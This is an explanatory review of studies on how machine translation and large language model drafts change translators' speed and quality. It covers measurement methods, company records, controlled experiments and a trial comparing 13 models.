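# How AI assistance changes the speed and quality of skilled work: the evidence from translation

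## What post-editing is and how speed and quality are measured

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation until it meets a required standard. Translators used to write translations from scratch, but many professionals now check and repair a draft that software produces in seconds. Researchers have timed and graded this work for more than a decade, which makes translation one of the best-measured cases of AI assistance for skilled workers. Translation is well suited to measurement because every translator in an experiment can start from the same text, software can log each keystroke, and other translators can judge the result.

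### From source text to edited draft

Unaided translation means translating from the source text without a machine draft, though professionals still usually work with software. Their program shows source and translation side by side, cut into segments of about a sentence, and searches a translation memory, a database of sentences that people have already translated. When a new sentence resembles a stored one, the program offers the old translation for reuse. Translators call an inexact match a fuzzy match. *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, by do Carmo and Moorkens, gives the usual cut-off as a 75% resemblance, below which clients pay the full rate. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed the records of a company whose translators had the memory for both unaided translation and post-editing, so the machine draft was the main difference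 between the two services.

Machine translation can translate sentences that no one has translated before. Early systems applied hand-written rules. Statistical systems then learned from large collections of existing translations which phrases tend to correspond, and built sentences from those phrases. Neural systems replaced these with a single network that reads the sentence and writes the translation word by word. Their output is usually fluent, but Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* that this fluency can make editing more demanding and more prone to error, because mistakes in meaning are hard to notice in a smooth sentence.

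The newest systems are large language models (LLMs), general-purpose text generators that translate on request and accept further instructions. The organisers of WMT (2026), the field's annual competition, were considering test instructions that included using formal or informal address, following glossaries and imitating a user's slang. LLMs can also produce several drafts and choose among them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write a pool of candidate translations for each passage, then compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

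*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows what a post-editor does. A machine translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". But *eingeben* means to enter something in the sense of putting it in, as one enters a password. The verb for going in is *eintreten*, which takes a different auxiliary and a preposition, so a post-editor would change the draft to "Ich bin in die Burrata-Dimension eingetreten". An unaided translator types the whole sentence, while the post-editor reads the source and the draft, notices the wrong verb, and changes a few words.

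Raw machine output is the draft before anyone has edited it. Plain post-editing means correcting this draft without further software help. One form of further help is quality estimation, software that predicts how good a translation is, or where its errors lie, without a human translation to compare it with. Its predictions can appear as highlights, which are coloured marks on the words most likely to be wrong (here, *eingegeben*). A correction suggestion also offers a replacement for the marked passage (*eingetreten*).

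The required standard varies too. Moorkens, in *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, describes light post-editing, for readers who need only the gist, and full post-editing, whose result readers may be unable to tell from human work. Light editing saves time almost by definition, so a speed figure means little without the standard the editors had to reach. Post-editing also differs from revision, in which a second translator checks a colleague's finished translation. Many clients treat the two as the same job, but do Carmo and Moorkens argue that they differ because the machine's output is only a set of suggestions and the post-editor is responsible for the final text. They propose that once an editor has to change more than about a quarter of a sentence, the work should count as translation.

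### Three comparisons

A claim that a tool helps translators always rests on a comparison, and the answer can change with the comparison.

The most familiar comparison is between assisted and unaided work. If a person does better with AI than without it, the result is called *augmentation*. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) quotes a definition of productivity that compares the amount of text an experienced translator could translate in a given time with the amount of machine output the same person could edit in that time.

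Another comparison is between more and less assistance, such as post-editing with highlights and plain post-editing. It measures what an added feature contributes once the translator already has a draft. The last comparison is between the assisted person and the machine alone, which shows whether the person improved the raw output at all. A person with AI who does better than both the unaided person and the AI alone has achieved *complementarity*, which is harder to achieve than augmentation.

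An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A company sells a tool that supplies a draft with highlights, and a translator tries four ways of producing the same kind of 1,000-word text.

| Way of working | Minutes of the translator's time | Quality score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided translation | 120 | 84 |
| Raw machine output | 0 | 91 |
| Plain post-editing | 80 | 90 |
| Post-editing with highlights | 84 | 89 |

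With the tool, the translator takes 30% less time than when working unaided, and the translation scores five points higher. Compared with plain post-editing, however, the work takes four minutes longer because the translator follows up coloured marks, some of them false alarms, and the score is one point lower. The translation also scores two points below the raw machine output, despite 84 minutes of skilled work, because the translator rewrote some passages that were already right. The company could truthfully advertise the 30% saving, but all of it comes from the machine draft, so a translator who already post-edits would gain nothing by buying the highlights.

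### Measuring speed

Many researchers follow the translation scholar Hans Krings, who in 2001 divided the effort of post-editing into temporal effort (time), technical effort (deletions, insertions and other changes) and cognitive effort (thinking, which researchers estimate from pauses or eye movements). Most results on speed concern temporal effort.

The translation industry usually measures speed in words per hour. Terribile describes one company's software, which divides the number of words in the source text by the time the translator spends in the program. Other researchers use source characters per second, which accounts for differences in word length. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *QE4PE*, an experiment on highlights, using the time for whole documents. Others report seconds per word or per sentence. With any of these units, a few extreme jobs can pull the average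 far from the typical job, so Terribile also looked at the range that holds the middle half of jobs.

Some studies report time saved, the percentage fall in the time a task takes, and others report the percentage rise in output per hour. These measures give different numbers for the same change. If a task takes 30% less time, output per hour rises to 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times the old level, a gain of 43%, so "30% faster" and "43% more productive" may describe the same result. In the invented example, the translator goes from 500 words per hour to 714. If a task takes 19% longer, output per hour falls to 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 of the old level, a loss of 16%. The difference between the two measures is minor for small changes (10% less time is 11% more output), but halving the time doubles the output.

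Measured speed also depends on which parts of the work are timed. Translation programs can time each sentence while the translator's cursor is in it. Zouhar and colleagues measured "think time", from the cursor's arrival to the translator's first edit, and total time, from the cursor's arrival until the translator confirms the sentence. This method can leave out time spent reading the whole text before starting, rereading it at the end, and doing any browser or dictionary searches that the program does not log.

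*Translators' Use of Digital Resources during Translation* (Hvelplund, 2017) recorded the screens and eye movements of 18 professionals as they translated from English into Danish. They spent 19.4% of their time consulting dictionaries, search engines and other digital resources, with 25.3% for specialist texts and 11.8% for literary ones. A study that times only the typing in the active sentence could therefore miss about a quarter of the time spent on a specialist text.

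Researchers also have to remove breaks from the recorded time, and every rule for doing so removes some work as well. The software in Terribile's data deletes any stretch of more than two minutes without activity. This would keep most single look-ups, which averaged under ten seconds in an earlier analysis of Hvelplund's translators, but it would delete a long search or the reading of a client's briefing. Sarti and colleagues removed pauses of more than five minutes and found that this choice did not affect their results. Zouhar and colleagues capped think time at ten seconds per word and warned that the choice of filter had a significant impact in their data.

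Such losses may differ between assisted and unaided work, which would distort the comparison. A draft that already contains the right technical term saves the translator a search, while a doubtful term may prompt a search that would not otherwise have been needed. A timer that excludes searches leaves out both the time saved and the time added. Timing the whole text from opening to delivery includes both, but also includes more of the breaks.

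Keystroke logs measure the technical side, and *edit distance* is a substitute that needs only the draft and the final text. In Terribile's simplified form, it is the smallest number of character changes that would turn the draft into the final text, divided by the length of the final text. Correcting the burrata sentence takes at least ten character changes, counting the capital letter at the start, so its edit distance is 10 ÷ 45, or 22%. An editor who deletes *habe* and *eingegeben* and types the new words in full would press more than thirty keys. Do Carmo and Moorkens point out that editors also backtrack and change their minds, and none of that shows in the finished text. Edit distance also leaves out time spent thinking. An editor may spend a minute deciding that a sentence is correct, and its edit distance will be zero. Terribile found that edit distance was too weakly related to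 speed to be used as a measure of it.

### Measuring quality

Researchers measure quality by asking independent translators to judge the translation against its source. The grading should be blind, meaning the grader does not know whether a person, a machine or both produced the translation. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people can perceive identical translations differently depending on whether they are labeled as machine or human work.

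The simplest way to judge a translation is to score it from 0 to 100. This is quick, but graders use the scale differently. The main alternative is to mark every error and weight it by severity. In the common scheme, a major error, such as a change of meaning, adds 5 penalty points and a minor one, such as a slip of grammar or style, adds 1. Kocmi and colleagues explain that longer passages collect more penalty points at the same level of quality, and that one mistake can count several times. In the burrata sentence, the grader marked both the auxiliary and the main verb, so a single confusion about *enter* counted as two errors.

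Their own method, error span annotation (ESA), combines the two. The grader marks the major and minor errors, then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. The burrata draft received 70. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) refines the method by showing the grader several translations of the same document at once, which made grading faster and less noisy.

One grader's scores are weak evidence, mainly because graders often disagree. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement between human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers often require 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. The graders fell short of that in nearly every language pair and type of text, although the paper notes that the threshold may be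 too strict for so subjective a task. When two graders marked errors in the same text, only about half the marks overlapped, even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. Whole groups of graders can also differ. Kocmi and colleagues report that when two groups applied the same error-marking scheme to the same German translations, one marked 0.53 errors per passage and the other 3.37. If one grader had scored the unaided translations and another the post-edited ones, differences between the graders alone could have produced a gap that large. A sound study uses several graders and has each of them judge translations from every way of working.

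Average scores can also hide rare but serious mistakes, such as a wrong number in a medical text. Some researchers therefore plant serious errors in the draft to see whether editors catch them. Sarti and colleagues planted 13, including reversed negations and altered numbers. Because the researchers know where the errors are, this measure depends much less on the graders' opinions. It can also show the value of an editor who catches a serious error but doesn't raise the average score.

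Measured gains come from logged time or independent grading. They may differ from perceived gains, which are the gains workers report or predict.

### Designing a fair test

Commercial records are plentiful but can be misleading. At Terribile's company, project managers chose between post-editing and unaided translation case by case, partly based on how good they expected the machine translation to be. A difference in speed between the two services therefore combines the effect of the machine draft with the effect of choosing easier texts for post-editing.

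Random assignment removes this problem because the groups then differ systematically only in the kind of help they get. But translators vary so much in speed that, in a small experiment, the fast ones can still end up in the same group by chance. To reduce this risk, Sarti and colleagues used a warm-up task to sort translators into faster, average and slower bands, then randomly assigned people from each band to the different kinds of help.

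In a within-person design, each translator works in more than one way, on different texts, and so serves as their own comparison. Researchers rotate the texts and their order because an easy text or growing fatigue could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true effect. An estimate of 10% time saved with an interval from −15% to 35% is compatible with both a large saving and a slowdown. Studies with few translators often produce intervals that wide.

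To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If translators' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 5 points is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average translator above about 69% of the unassisted group.

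## How much time a machine draft saves

A machine draft saves the translator most of the typing but adds the work of checking it against the source. Most researchers who have timed both ways of working have found a net saving. The saving ranges from nothing to more than half of the working time, and simple arithmetic explains much of the variation.

### Checking and repairing

Suppose a translator needs *T* seconds to translate a sentence unaided. Given a draft, the translator first spends *c* seconds checking it. A share *q* of the drafts need no change, and there the work ends. The rest need a repair, which takes another *f* seconds. The average time per sentence is then

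*c* + (1 − *q*)*f*

and the draft saves time if this comes to less than *T*.

Suppose a translator takes *T* = 60 seconds to translate a sentence from scratch, *c* = 20 seconds to check a machine draft, and *f* = 45 more seconds to fix a draft that needs changes. These numbers are illustrative, though a ten-word sentence takes 60 seconds at 600 words an hour. If 60% of the drafts need no change, the average time is 20 + 0.4 × 45 = 38 seconds, 37% less than without a draft. If only 10% need no change, the average is 20 + 0.9 × 45 = 60.5 seconds, slightly slower than without a draft. The translator breaks even when the share of drafts that need no change is 1 − (*T* − *c*)/*f*, about 11% in this example.

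Even a perfect draft saves at most two thirds of the time in this example, because the translator must still spend 20 of the 60 seconds checking it. In general, the largest possible saving is 1 − *c*/*T*, and a better machine can't raise it unless translators also check faster. Checking time can't fall to zero, because the translator has to read both sentences. At the ordinary reading speeds Terribile cites, 200 to 330 words a minute, it takes four to six seconds to read a ten-word sentence and its ten-word translation once. The rest of the checking time is spent comparing the two, and a translator in a hurry can shorten it only by comparing less carefully.

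The possible loss is also limited, because a translator who sees that a draft is hopeless can delete it and start again. The worst case is therefore roughly *c* + *T*, or 80 seconds in the example.

The formula treats *f* as a single number, but some repairs take two seconds and others several minutes, and the long ones can account for most of the average. The value of *f* also changes with the machine, since a better one may leave faults that are smaller and quicker to fix, or ones that are harder to find.

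### One company's records

Terribile's analysis uses the largest set of timings. It covers about 66 million words of unaided translation and almost 24 million post-edited words, which 879 linguists at one company produced in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. Most of the texts were marketing material. The linguists aimed for publishable quality in both translation and post-editing, and a second linguist revised every text.

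On average, post-editors produced 66% more words per hour than unaided translators. This means they took about 40% less time for the same number of words, although Terribile calls the gain "time-savings of 66%". The middle half of unaided jobs ran at 330 to 820 words per hour, and the middle half of post-editing jobs at 530 to 1,440. At those speeds, a 1,000-word text took 1.2 to 3 hours unaided and 0.7 to 1.9 hours with a machine draft. Many post-editing jobs were therefore slower than many unaided ones.

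The effect on speed varied widely between languages. From English into French, post-editors were 130% faster, so the work took less than half the time. From English into Swedish, they were 7% slower across more than a million words. One possible reason is that the company's Swedish translators were already quick. The middle half of their unaided jobs ran at 780 to 2,080 words per hour, compared with 320 to 680 for French. In the formula, when *T* is small, a draft can save little time.

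Across all jobs, post-editing from English into Polish looked 18% faster than unaided work, but this average included some implausible speeds. One post-editor had apparently worked at 9,721 words per hour while changing about a fifth of the text. This must be a measurement error, since Terribile calculates that a very fast reader who only read the source and the draft, without typing anything, could manage 9,900. Without the extreme values, which made up 11% of the post-editing jobs, post-editing averaged 520 words per hour, against 544 for unaided work. Some of the excluded speeds were probably accurate, since 1,709 or 2,378 words per hour is possible, so the true difference may lie between the two results.

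Terribile's paper concludes from this that post-editing slowed the work in 89% of tasks, which is too strong. Those tasks were slower *on average*, as Terribile wrote in a later summary for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, and many of them may still have been faster than unaided translation would have been.

Individual translators varied as much as languages did, and their speeds differed more in post-editing than in unaided work. When Terribile averaged each translator's speeds, the middle half fell within a range 616 words per hour wide in post-editing and 394 wide in unaided work. An earlier study of 20 translators at the European Commission, which Terribile cites, also found a wider spread in post-editing, with averages from 410 to 910 words per hour, compared with 450 to 720 unaided.

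Machine drafts made working times more predictable when measured in hours per text, as the spread between linguists was 22% narrower in post-editing. A gain of 250 words per hour saves two hours on a 1,000-word text for someone who starts at 250 words per hour, but only twelve minutes for someone who starts at 1,000. Large differences in words per hour among fast workers therefore amount to little time. For the same reason, an average of words per hour gives more weight to the fastest jobs, so the 40% saving only approximates the hours that the company actually saved.

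The bigger doubt is whether the machine drafts caused the time savings, because managers picked the jobs for post-editing. They tended to choose well-structured, repetitive source texts. The linguists also differed, since only 22% of those who translated unaided also took post-editing work.

Revisers were 38% faster on post-edited texts, even though their task should be the same whether or not the first linguist had a machine draft. Terribile suggests that revisers may take post-edited texts less seriously, or that the texts reach them in better condition, perhaps because the source was easier. If easier texts are the reason, they also sped up the translation stage, and part of the 66% isn't due to the machine. We can't tell from the records how large that part is.

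### Experiments with earlier systems

Experiments avoid this problem, but the earliest ones were discouraging. Around 1990, Krings tested post-editing with the rule-based systems of the time and found that it cut translation time by 7% on paper but lengthened it by 20% on a computer screen (recounted in Green, Heer and Manning, 2013, *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*).

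Statistical systems brought the first large gains, mostly in trials that software companies ran on their own manuals and menus. The best-known trial took place at Autodesk in 2010. Green and colleagues report that it cut time by 74%, while *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) puts the savings at up to 40%. The 74% was probably the rise in output per hour, which equals 43% less time.

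Green and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 48 professional translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. The translators worked on 27 English sentences from Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the 1896 Olympics and schizophrenia, translating some unaided and editing a Google Translate draft of others. The researchers chose at random which sentences came with a draft. Editing a draft was significantly faster than translating unaided in all three languages, even after accounting for differences between translators and between sentences.

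Their logs of keyboard and mouse activity also show that unaided translators read, then typed, then revised, in three distinct phases. Post-editors had no such phases and spent a larger share of their time pausing, as one would expect if checking had replaced typing as their main work. The set-up was artificial, however, because translators saw one sentence at a time and could not go back to a sentence after submitting it.

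Läubli and colleagues tested neural drafts under ordinary working conditions, with the four in-house translators of a Swiss bank. Each translated four German texts of about 1,000 words on funding or investing, with an hour for each text. Two translators worked into French and two into Italian. Even without machine drafts, they had their usual online dictionaries, translation memory and database of approved terms, which made it harder for the drafts to show a gain. The machine drafted only sentences for which the memory had no match of at least 80%.

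With machine drafts, speed into French rose from 585 to 934 words per hour, a 60% gain that cut the time per word by 37%. Speed into Italian rose from 453 to 495, a 9% gain that was not statistically significant. This gap may not reflect a difference between the languages, because only two people translated into each and one of them accounts for most of the weak Italian result. The two French translators gained 31% and 87%, while one Italian translator gained 32% and the other was 8% slower with drafts. The researchers also mention that the Italian system was trained on only about half as many banking sentences as the French one, and that the Italian translators spent more effort on changes of style.

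*DivEMT* (2022) provides the fullest comparison of languages. In this experiment, 18 professionals, three per language, translated the same 112 short English documents (9,626 words in all) into six languages. The translators produced every document in three ways: unaided, from a Google Translate draft, and from a draft by mBART-50, a weaker system whose code anyone can download. The gains are in words per minute.

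| Target language | Unaided speed (words per minute) | Gain with Google Translate | Gain with mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | +119% | +61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | +96% | +95% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | +84% | +10% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | +71% | +14% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | +34% | +12% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | +32% | +23% |

Post-editing was faster than unaided work in every language with both systems. Google's drafts saved between 24% and 54% of the time, and mBART-50's between 9% and 49%. The researchers chose languages in which mBART-50 had been trained on similar amounts of text. They suggest that post-editing saves less time when a language is distant from English or expresses a lot of grammar through word endings, but six languages are too few to establish this. With three translators per language, the differences between languages in the table partly reflect differences between people.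 The Turkish translators were the fastest without help and gained little, much like the Swedish translators in Terribile's records.

*DivEMT* also measured how often translators accepted a Google Translate sentence unchanged, which gives real values for *q*. It was about 25% for Dutch and Italian and only 3% for Ukrainian and Vietnamese. With the illustrative numbers above, a share of 3% would make post-editing slower than unaided work, but the Ukrainian translators were much faster when post-editing. If *T* is still 60 seconds and *c* is 20, their repairs can have taken only about 15 to 20 seconds each, far less than the illustrative 45. Even drafts that nearly always need a change can therefore save a lot of time if the changes are quick.

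Students have gained less reliably than these professionals. In an early test of Google's neural system, Xiangling Wang and co-workers had 30 postgraduates translate from English into Chinese, and the drafts made them significantly faster only on specialised texts. Sun, Wang and Jia (2025), in *Direction matters*, timed 31 Chinese students on two short news passages, one in each direction, and found post-editing faster, especially into the students' native language. But all the students had translated the same passages unaided two months earlier, so part of the gain may come from having seen the texts before. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, compared separate groups of trainees. The post-editors averaged 41.0 minutes, 11% less than the unaided group's 46.3, but the difference was not statistically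 significant.

### Why fewer edits need not mean less time

Corrections are easier to count than minutes, and some agencies pay post-editors according to how much of the draft they change. This assumes that fewer changes mean less work. Sánchez-Gijón, Moorkens and Way (2019) tested this assumption in *Post-Editing Neural Machine Translation vs. Translation Memory Segments* by comparing neural drafts with fuzzy matches from a translation memory.

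Eight experienced English–Spanish translators each edited about 30 sentences from software documentation. Half of the suggestions came from Microsoft's Bing translator and half were fuzzy matches from the translation memory, and the translators did not know which were which. The machine's suggestions needed significantly less editing, and at least a quarter of them needed none. Yet the translators spent an average of 22.5 seconds on each machine suggestion and 20.5 seconds on each fuzzy match. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that machine drafts are slower to edit, but the reduction in editing did not measurably save time.

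Translators handled between half and three quarters of the machine's suggestions at least as quickly as the fuzzy matches but spent far longer on the rest, a split that the averages don't show. In 45 timings from three of the eight translators, the median time on a machine suggestion was 2.7 seconds and the mean was 29.3. The slowest sentence took 303 seconds, which alone added almost seven seconds to the mean. Fewer fuzzy matches took unexpectedly long.

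Part of this comes from the design. The two longest sentences, of 49 and 54 words, happened to be in the machine's half and raised its average. The timer also recorded a quarter of those three translators' edits as taking no time, so they must have read the sentences while the timer was off or accepted them unread. No one translated these sentences unaided, so the experiment gives no estimate of how much time either kind of suggestion saves.

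Still, the result makes sense because the repair time *f* includes finding the fault and deciding what to do about it as well as typing the correction, and edit distance counts only the typing. A fuzzy match usually differs from the new sentence in one place, such as a version number or the name of a menu, and the translator can replace half a line without much thought. A neural draft may contain a single wrong word anywhere in a fluent sentence, and finding it can take far longer than replacing it. Translation programs also normally mark where a fuzzy match differs from the new source sentence. Sánchez-Gijón and colleagues left these marks out and note that the matches might have been even faster to edit with them.

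The weak link between editing and speed in Terribile's much larger set of records supports the same conclusion. The correlation between post-editing speed and the amount of change to the machine's draft was −0.37, which means that the more heavily edited of two randomly chosen jobs would be the slower one in roughly two cases out of three. When changes to translation-memory matches and repeated sentences were included, the correlation was −0.19, or about six cases in ten, where chance alone would give five.

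### Drafts from large language models

All the drafts above came from dedicated translation systems, but drafts from LLMs matter more for present-day work. *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between working from LLM drafts and unaided translation. Four professional literary translators worked from English into Italian on passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which is hard for a machine to translate because it is full of invented words. Each translator translated one passage from scratch and post-edited drafts of three others, each from a different model. The researchers rotated the passages so that each one was translated in all four ways.

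The three models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained further on 30,000 sentence pairs from modern fiction. The times below are totals for the four translators. The edit rate is an edit distance counted in words instead of characters and given as a percentage.

| Way of working | Total minutes | Time saved | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
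| Unaided translation | 115.7 | – | – |
| Post-editing GPT-4 | 64.3 | 44% | 54 |
| Post-editing Mistral-7B | 87.1 | 25% | 71 |
| Post-editing GPT-3.5 | 119.7 | −4% | 52 |

The best model saved nearly half the time, which corresponds to an 80% rise in output per hour. An earlier generation of systems saved literary translators less. Terribile cites a 2018 experiment in which translators of a novel went from 503 words per hour unaided to 685 with neural drafts, or 27% less time. The two results come from different books and different people, so the comparison is loose.

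Translators were slightly slower with GPT-3.5 drafts than without any draft. Castaldo and colleagues write that unaided translation took the longest, but in their timings it was four minutes faster than working with GPT-3.5. They also found that the GPT-3.5 drafts needed the fewest edits, a clearer case of what Sánchez-Gijón and colleagues had found. Translators edited the drafts from the two OpenAI models at almost the same rate, yet took nearly twice as long with GPT-3.5 as with the other model. They changed the Mistral drafts far more than either, but still saved a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's errors were harder to correct.

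The edit rates are also far above the level at which do Carmo and Moorkens would call the work translation. The translators were rewriting the text, yet GPT-4's draft nearly halved their time. As with the Ukrainian translators, making changes quickly mattered more than the share of sentences that needed none. A draft may help literary translators just by giving them a first version to react to, but the experiment did not test this.

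The exact figures are not fully reliable, for several reasons. Each total is the sum of only four working sessions, so one translator's slow hour on a difficult passage could account for much of the gap between two models. The translators could read the texts before the clock started, so every row in the table omits some of the reading time. The fourth translator changed much less of the GPT drafts than the others did, perhaps because this person aimed for a lighter standard of editing, which would make the times for both GPT models look better. Four translators are also far fewer than the 300 in Merali's trial, which is mainly evidence on whether better models save more time.

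The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. A stronger model might produce a larger share of drafts that need no change, or make mistakes that translators can fix faster. But the ceiling from the formula still applies. If translators of fiction take a third as long to check a passage as to translate it, no draft can save them more than two thirds of their time, and on Castaldo and colleagues' evidence, GPT-4 already saved 44%.

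## Whether better models save more time

Castaldo and colleagues' translators saved 44% of their time with GPT-4 and none with GPT-3.5, but a study of four people working on one novel can't show that better models generally save more. Merali (2024) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ranking 13 LLMs by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and timing 300 translators who worked with one of them or with no AI. Researchers already knew that LLMs get better at predicting text at a regular rate as their training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Merali tested whether the people who use the models also speed up at a regular rate.

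### A trial with 13 models

Merali hired the translators through two online marketplaces, Freelancer and Fiverr, and divided them evenly between Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. All translated from English and had at least a year of professional experience, and more than 70% had three years or more. Each translated one text without help, as a baseline, and then five more with whatever help they were randomly assigned. The main results use the 1,500 tasks after the baseline, out of 1,800 in total. The texts were single paragraphs of 73 to 114 words, including economics abstracts, a parliamentary question about a bad harvest and a passage of fiction.

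Everyone who finished earned $10, plus $2 for each translation that scored at least 6 out of 7. Three experienced translators graded the work and earned more if their grades were close to one another's. The average grade was below 5, so most translators were unlikely to earn a bonus on any given text and could raise their hourly pay only by working faster.

Translators took 600.7 seconds on average without AI and 413.8 seconds with one of the models, which is 31.1% less time or 45% more output per hour. At about 89 words per text, they worked at roughly 535 and 775 words per hour, both within the ordinary range at Terribile's company. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, which was not statistically significant. But Arabic translations scored about 1.7 points lower than Spanish ones, and after Merali adjusted for language and text, the gain was 0.24 points and statistically significant.

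The 31.1% estimate is imprecise because only 108 of the 1,500 tasks were done without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved by any AI runs from about 14% to 48%. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists file the plans of their trials, Merali first planned to leave half the tasks unaided, but two days later cut this to one in fourteen so that nearly all the data would go to comparing the models with one another.

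The comparison between models is more precise. Each tenfold rise in training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations, both statistically significant effects. Merali estimates that each numbered GPT model uses about 70 times the compute of the one before, which would save 22.7% of the time. Access to any model raised grades by only about 0.2 points on average, less than the gain from one tenfold rise in compute, so the smallest models probably left quality about the same as without AI.

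The 12.3% comes from fitting a straight line, in which each tenfold step takes 51 seconds off the average text. This trend can't continue for long, because after eight more steps a translation would take no time. Merali also fitted a curve in which each step takes off a constant percentage, which gives about 9%, with an interval from 2% to 15%. The evidence that larger models saved more time is good, but the exact rate depends on which curve is fitted.

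Merali's preferred measure was earnings per minute, which rose 16.1% with each tenfold increase in model compute. This measure deserves less weight than the timings because a few very fast translations probably dominate the average. That average was $1.18 a minute, but a translator who won every bonus and took the average 414 seconds per text would have earned only 53 cents a minute.

### Fast and slow translators

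Merali also split the translators by how long they took on the baseline text, calling the faster half high-skilled and the slower half low-skilled. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 4.9% for the faster half and 21.1% for the slower half. Merali concludes that better models help the least skilled most.

Both percentages match the seconds saved divided by the average time of all translators (427 seconds). But Merali's regression implies that, with a model of average size, the faster half took a little under four minutes per text and the slower half about ten. Dividing each group's saving by its own time would raise the faster half's percentage and lower the slower half's.

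| | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate time per text with AI | 234 seconds | 599 seconds |
| Time saved per tenfold rise in compute | 21 seconds | 90 seconds |
| As a share of everyone's average time (Merali's figures) | 4.9% | 21.1% |
| As a share of the group's own time | 9% | 15% |

The slower translators saved 90 seconds, more than four times the 21 seconds the faster half saved. In proportion to their own working time, the slower translators still saved more, but less than twice as much. An employer who pays by the hour would care about the seconds, but the proportions matter more for judging whether AI narrows the difference between workers. Merali did not test whether the proportions differ significantly, and the faster half's saving is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

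Time on one text is also a poor measure of skill. It classes a careful translator who checks every term as low-skilled, along with one who was interrupted during the baseline. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, discussed below, found no link between how fast nine professionals post-edited and how good their work was, although the two fastest were also the most experienced. However, chance delays are unlikely to have produced Merali's result, because they put some fast translators in the slow group, which makes the groups more alike and would usually hide a difference between them. The finding is therefore probably real, but it applies to slow translators, who are not necessarily less skilled.

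### Freelancers and short texts

The translators rated their own ability at 4.52 out of 5, and the graders gave their unaided work 4.51 out of 7. Merali excluded translators whose baseline work was too poor, but the remaining group may still be weaker than the staff of a bank or a translation agency. Such staff also have translation memories and approved terminology, which already provide some of the help a better model would give. Both differences suggest the trial overstates what experienced staff would gain.

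Translating a single paragraph also leaves out much of a professional's job, such as keeping terms consistent across a manual, following a client's glossary or rereading a long document before delivery. Better models may save little time on those tasks, or they may save more, since older LLMs were especially weak on long documents. Merali's ten-minute texts are too short to show which, a limitation Merali acknowledges. The models are also dated, and the largest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from 2024.

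### Earlier experiments on draft quality

Before LLMs, researchers tested the same idea by giving translators drafts from better and worse machine translation systems. They ranked the systems by BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation of the same text.

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, found that translators spent less time editing the output of better systems. They built nine statistical English–Spanish systems, each trained on half as much text as the one before, so the best had 256 times as much training text as the worst. Nine professional translators then edited four news texts of about 650 words each, with every translator receiving about the same amount of work from every system. Editing took 4.06 seconds per word with the best system and 5.03 with the worst.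 Each extra BLEU point saved about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4%. Between the worst and best systems, each tenfold increase in training text saved roughly 8.5% of editing time. This is close to the 9% that Merali's percentage curve gives for a tenfold increase in compute, though compute is not the same as training text.

Five years later, Zouhar and colleagues ran a similar test with neural systems, and the link almost disappeared. They used 13 English–Czech systems: Google's, Microsoft's and 11 of their own, most of them copies of one system taken at different points in its training. Fifteen professionals each edited the same 99 passages of news, legal, audit and technical text. Some passages came with no draft, and others came with a finished human translation, which the editors could not tell from a machine draft. The table shows some of the results.

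| Draft | BLEU score | Words replaced per passage | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the researchers' systems | 25.4 | 9.7 | 5.1 |
| Microsoft | 33.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Fastest of the researchers' systems | 36.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| System that translates whole documents | 37.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Google | 37.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Finished human translation | – | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| No draft | – | 22.2 | 6.0 |

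Drafts from better systems needed fewer corrections but did not reliably take less time to edit. The weakest system's drafts took less time than those of the document system, which scored 12 BLEU points higher. Across all 13 systems, each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.04 more seconds per word. Among the best eight, it was associated with half a second less per word, but Zouhar and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that better scores speed up editing. Editing a draft wasn't significantly faster than translating unaided, and with six of the systems it was slower on average.

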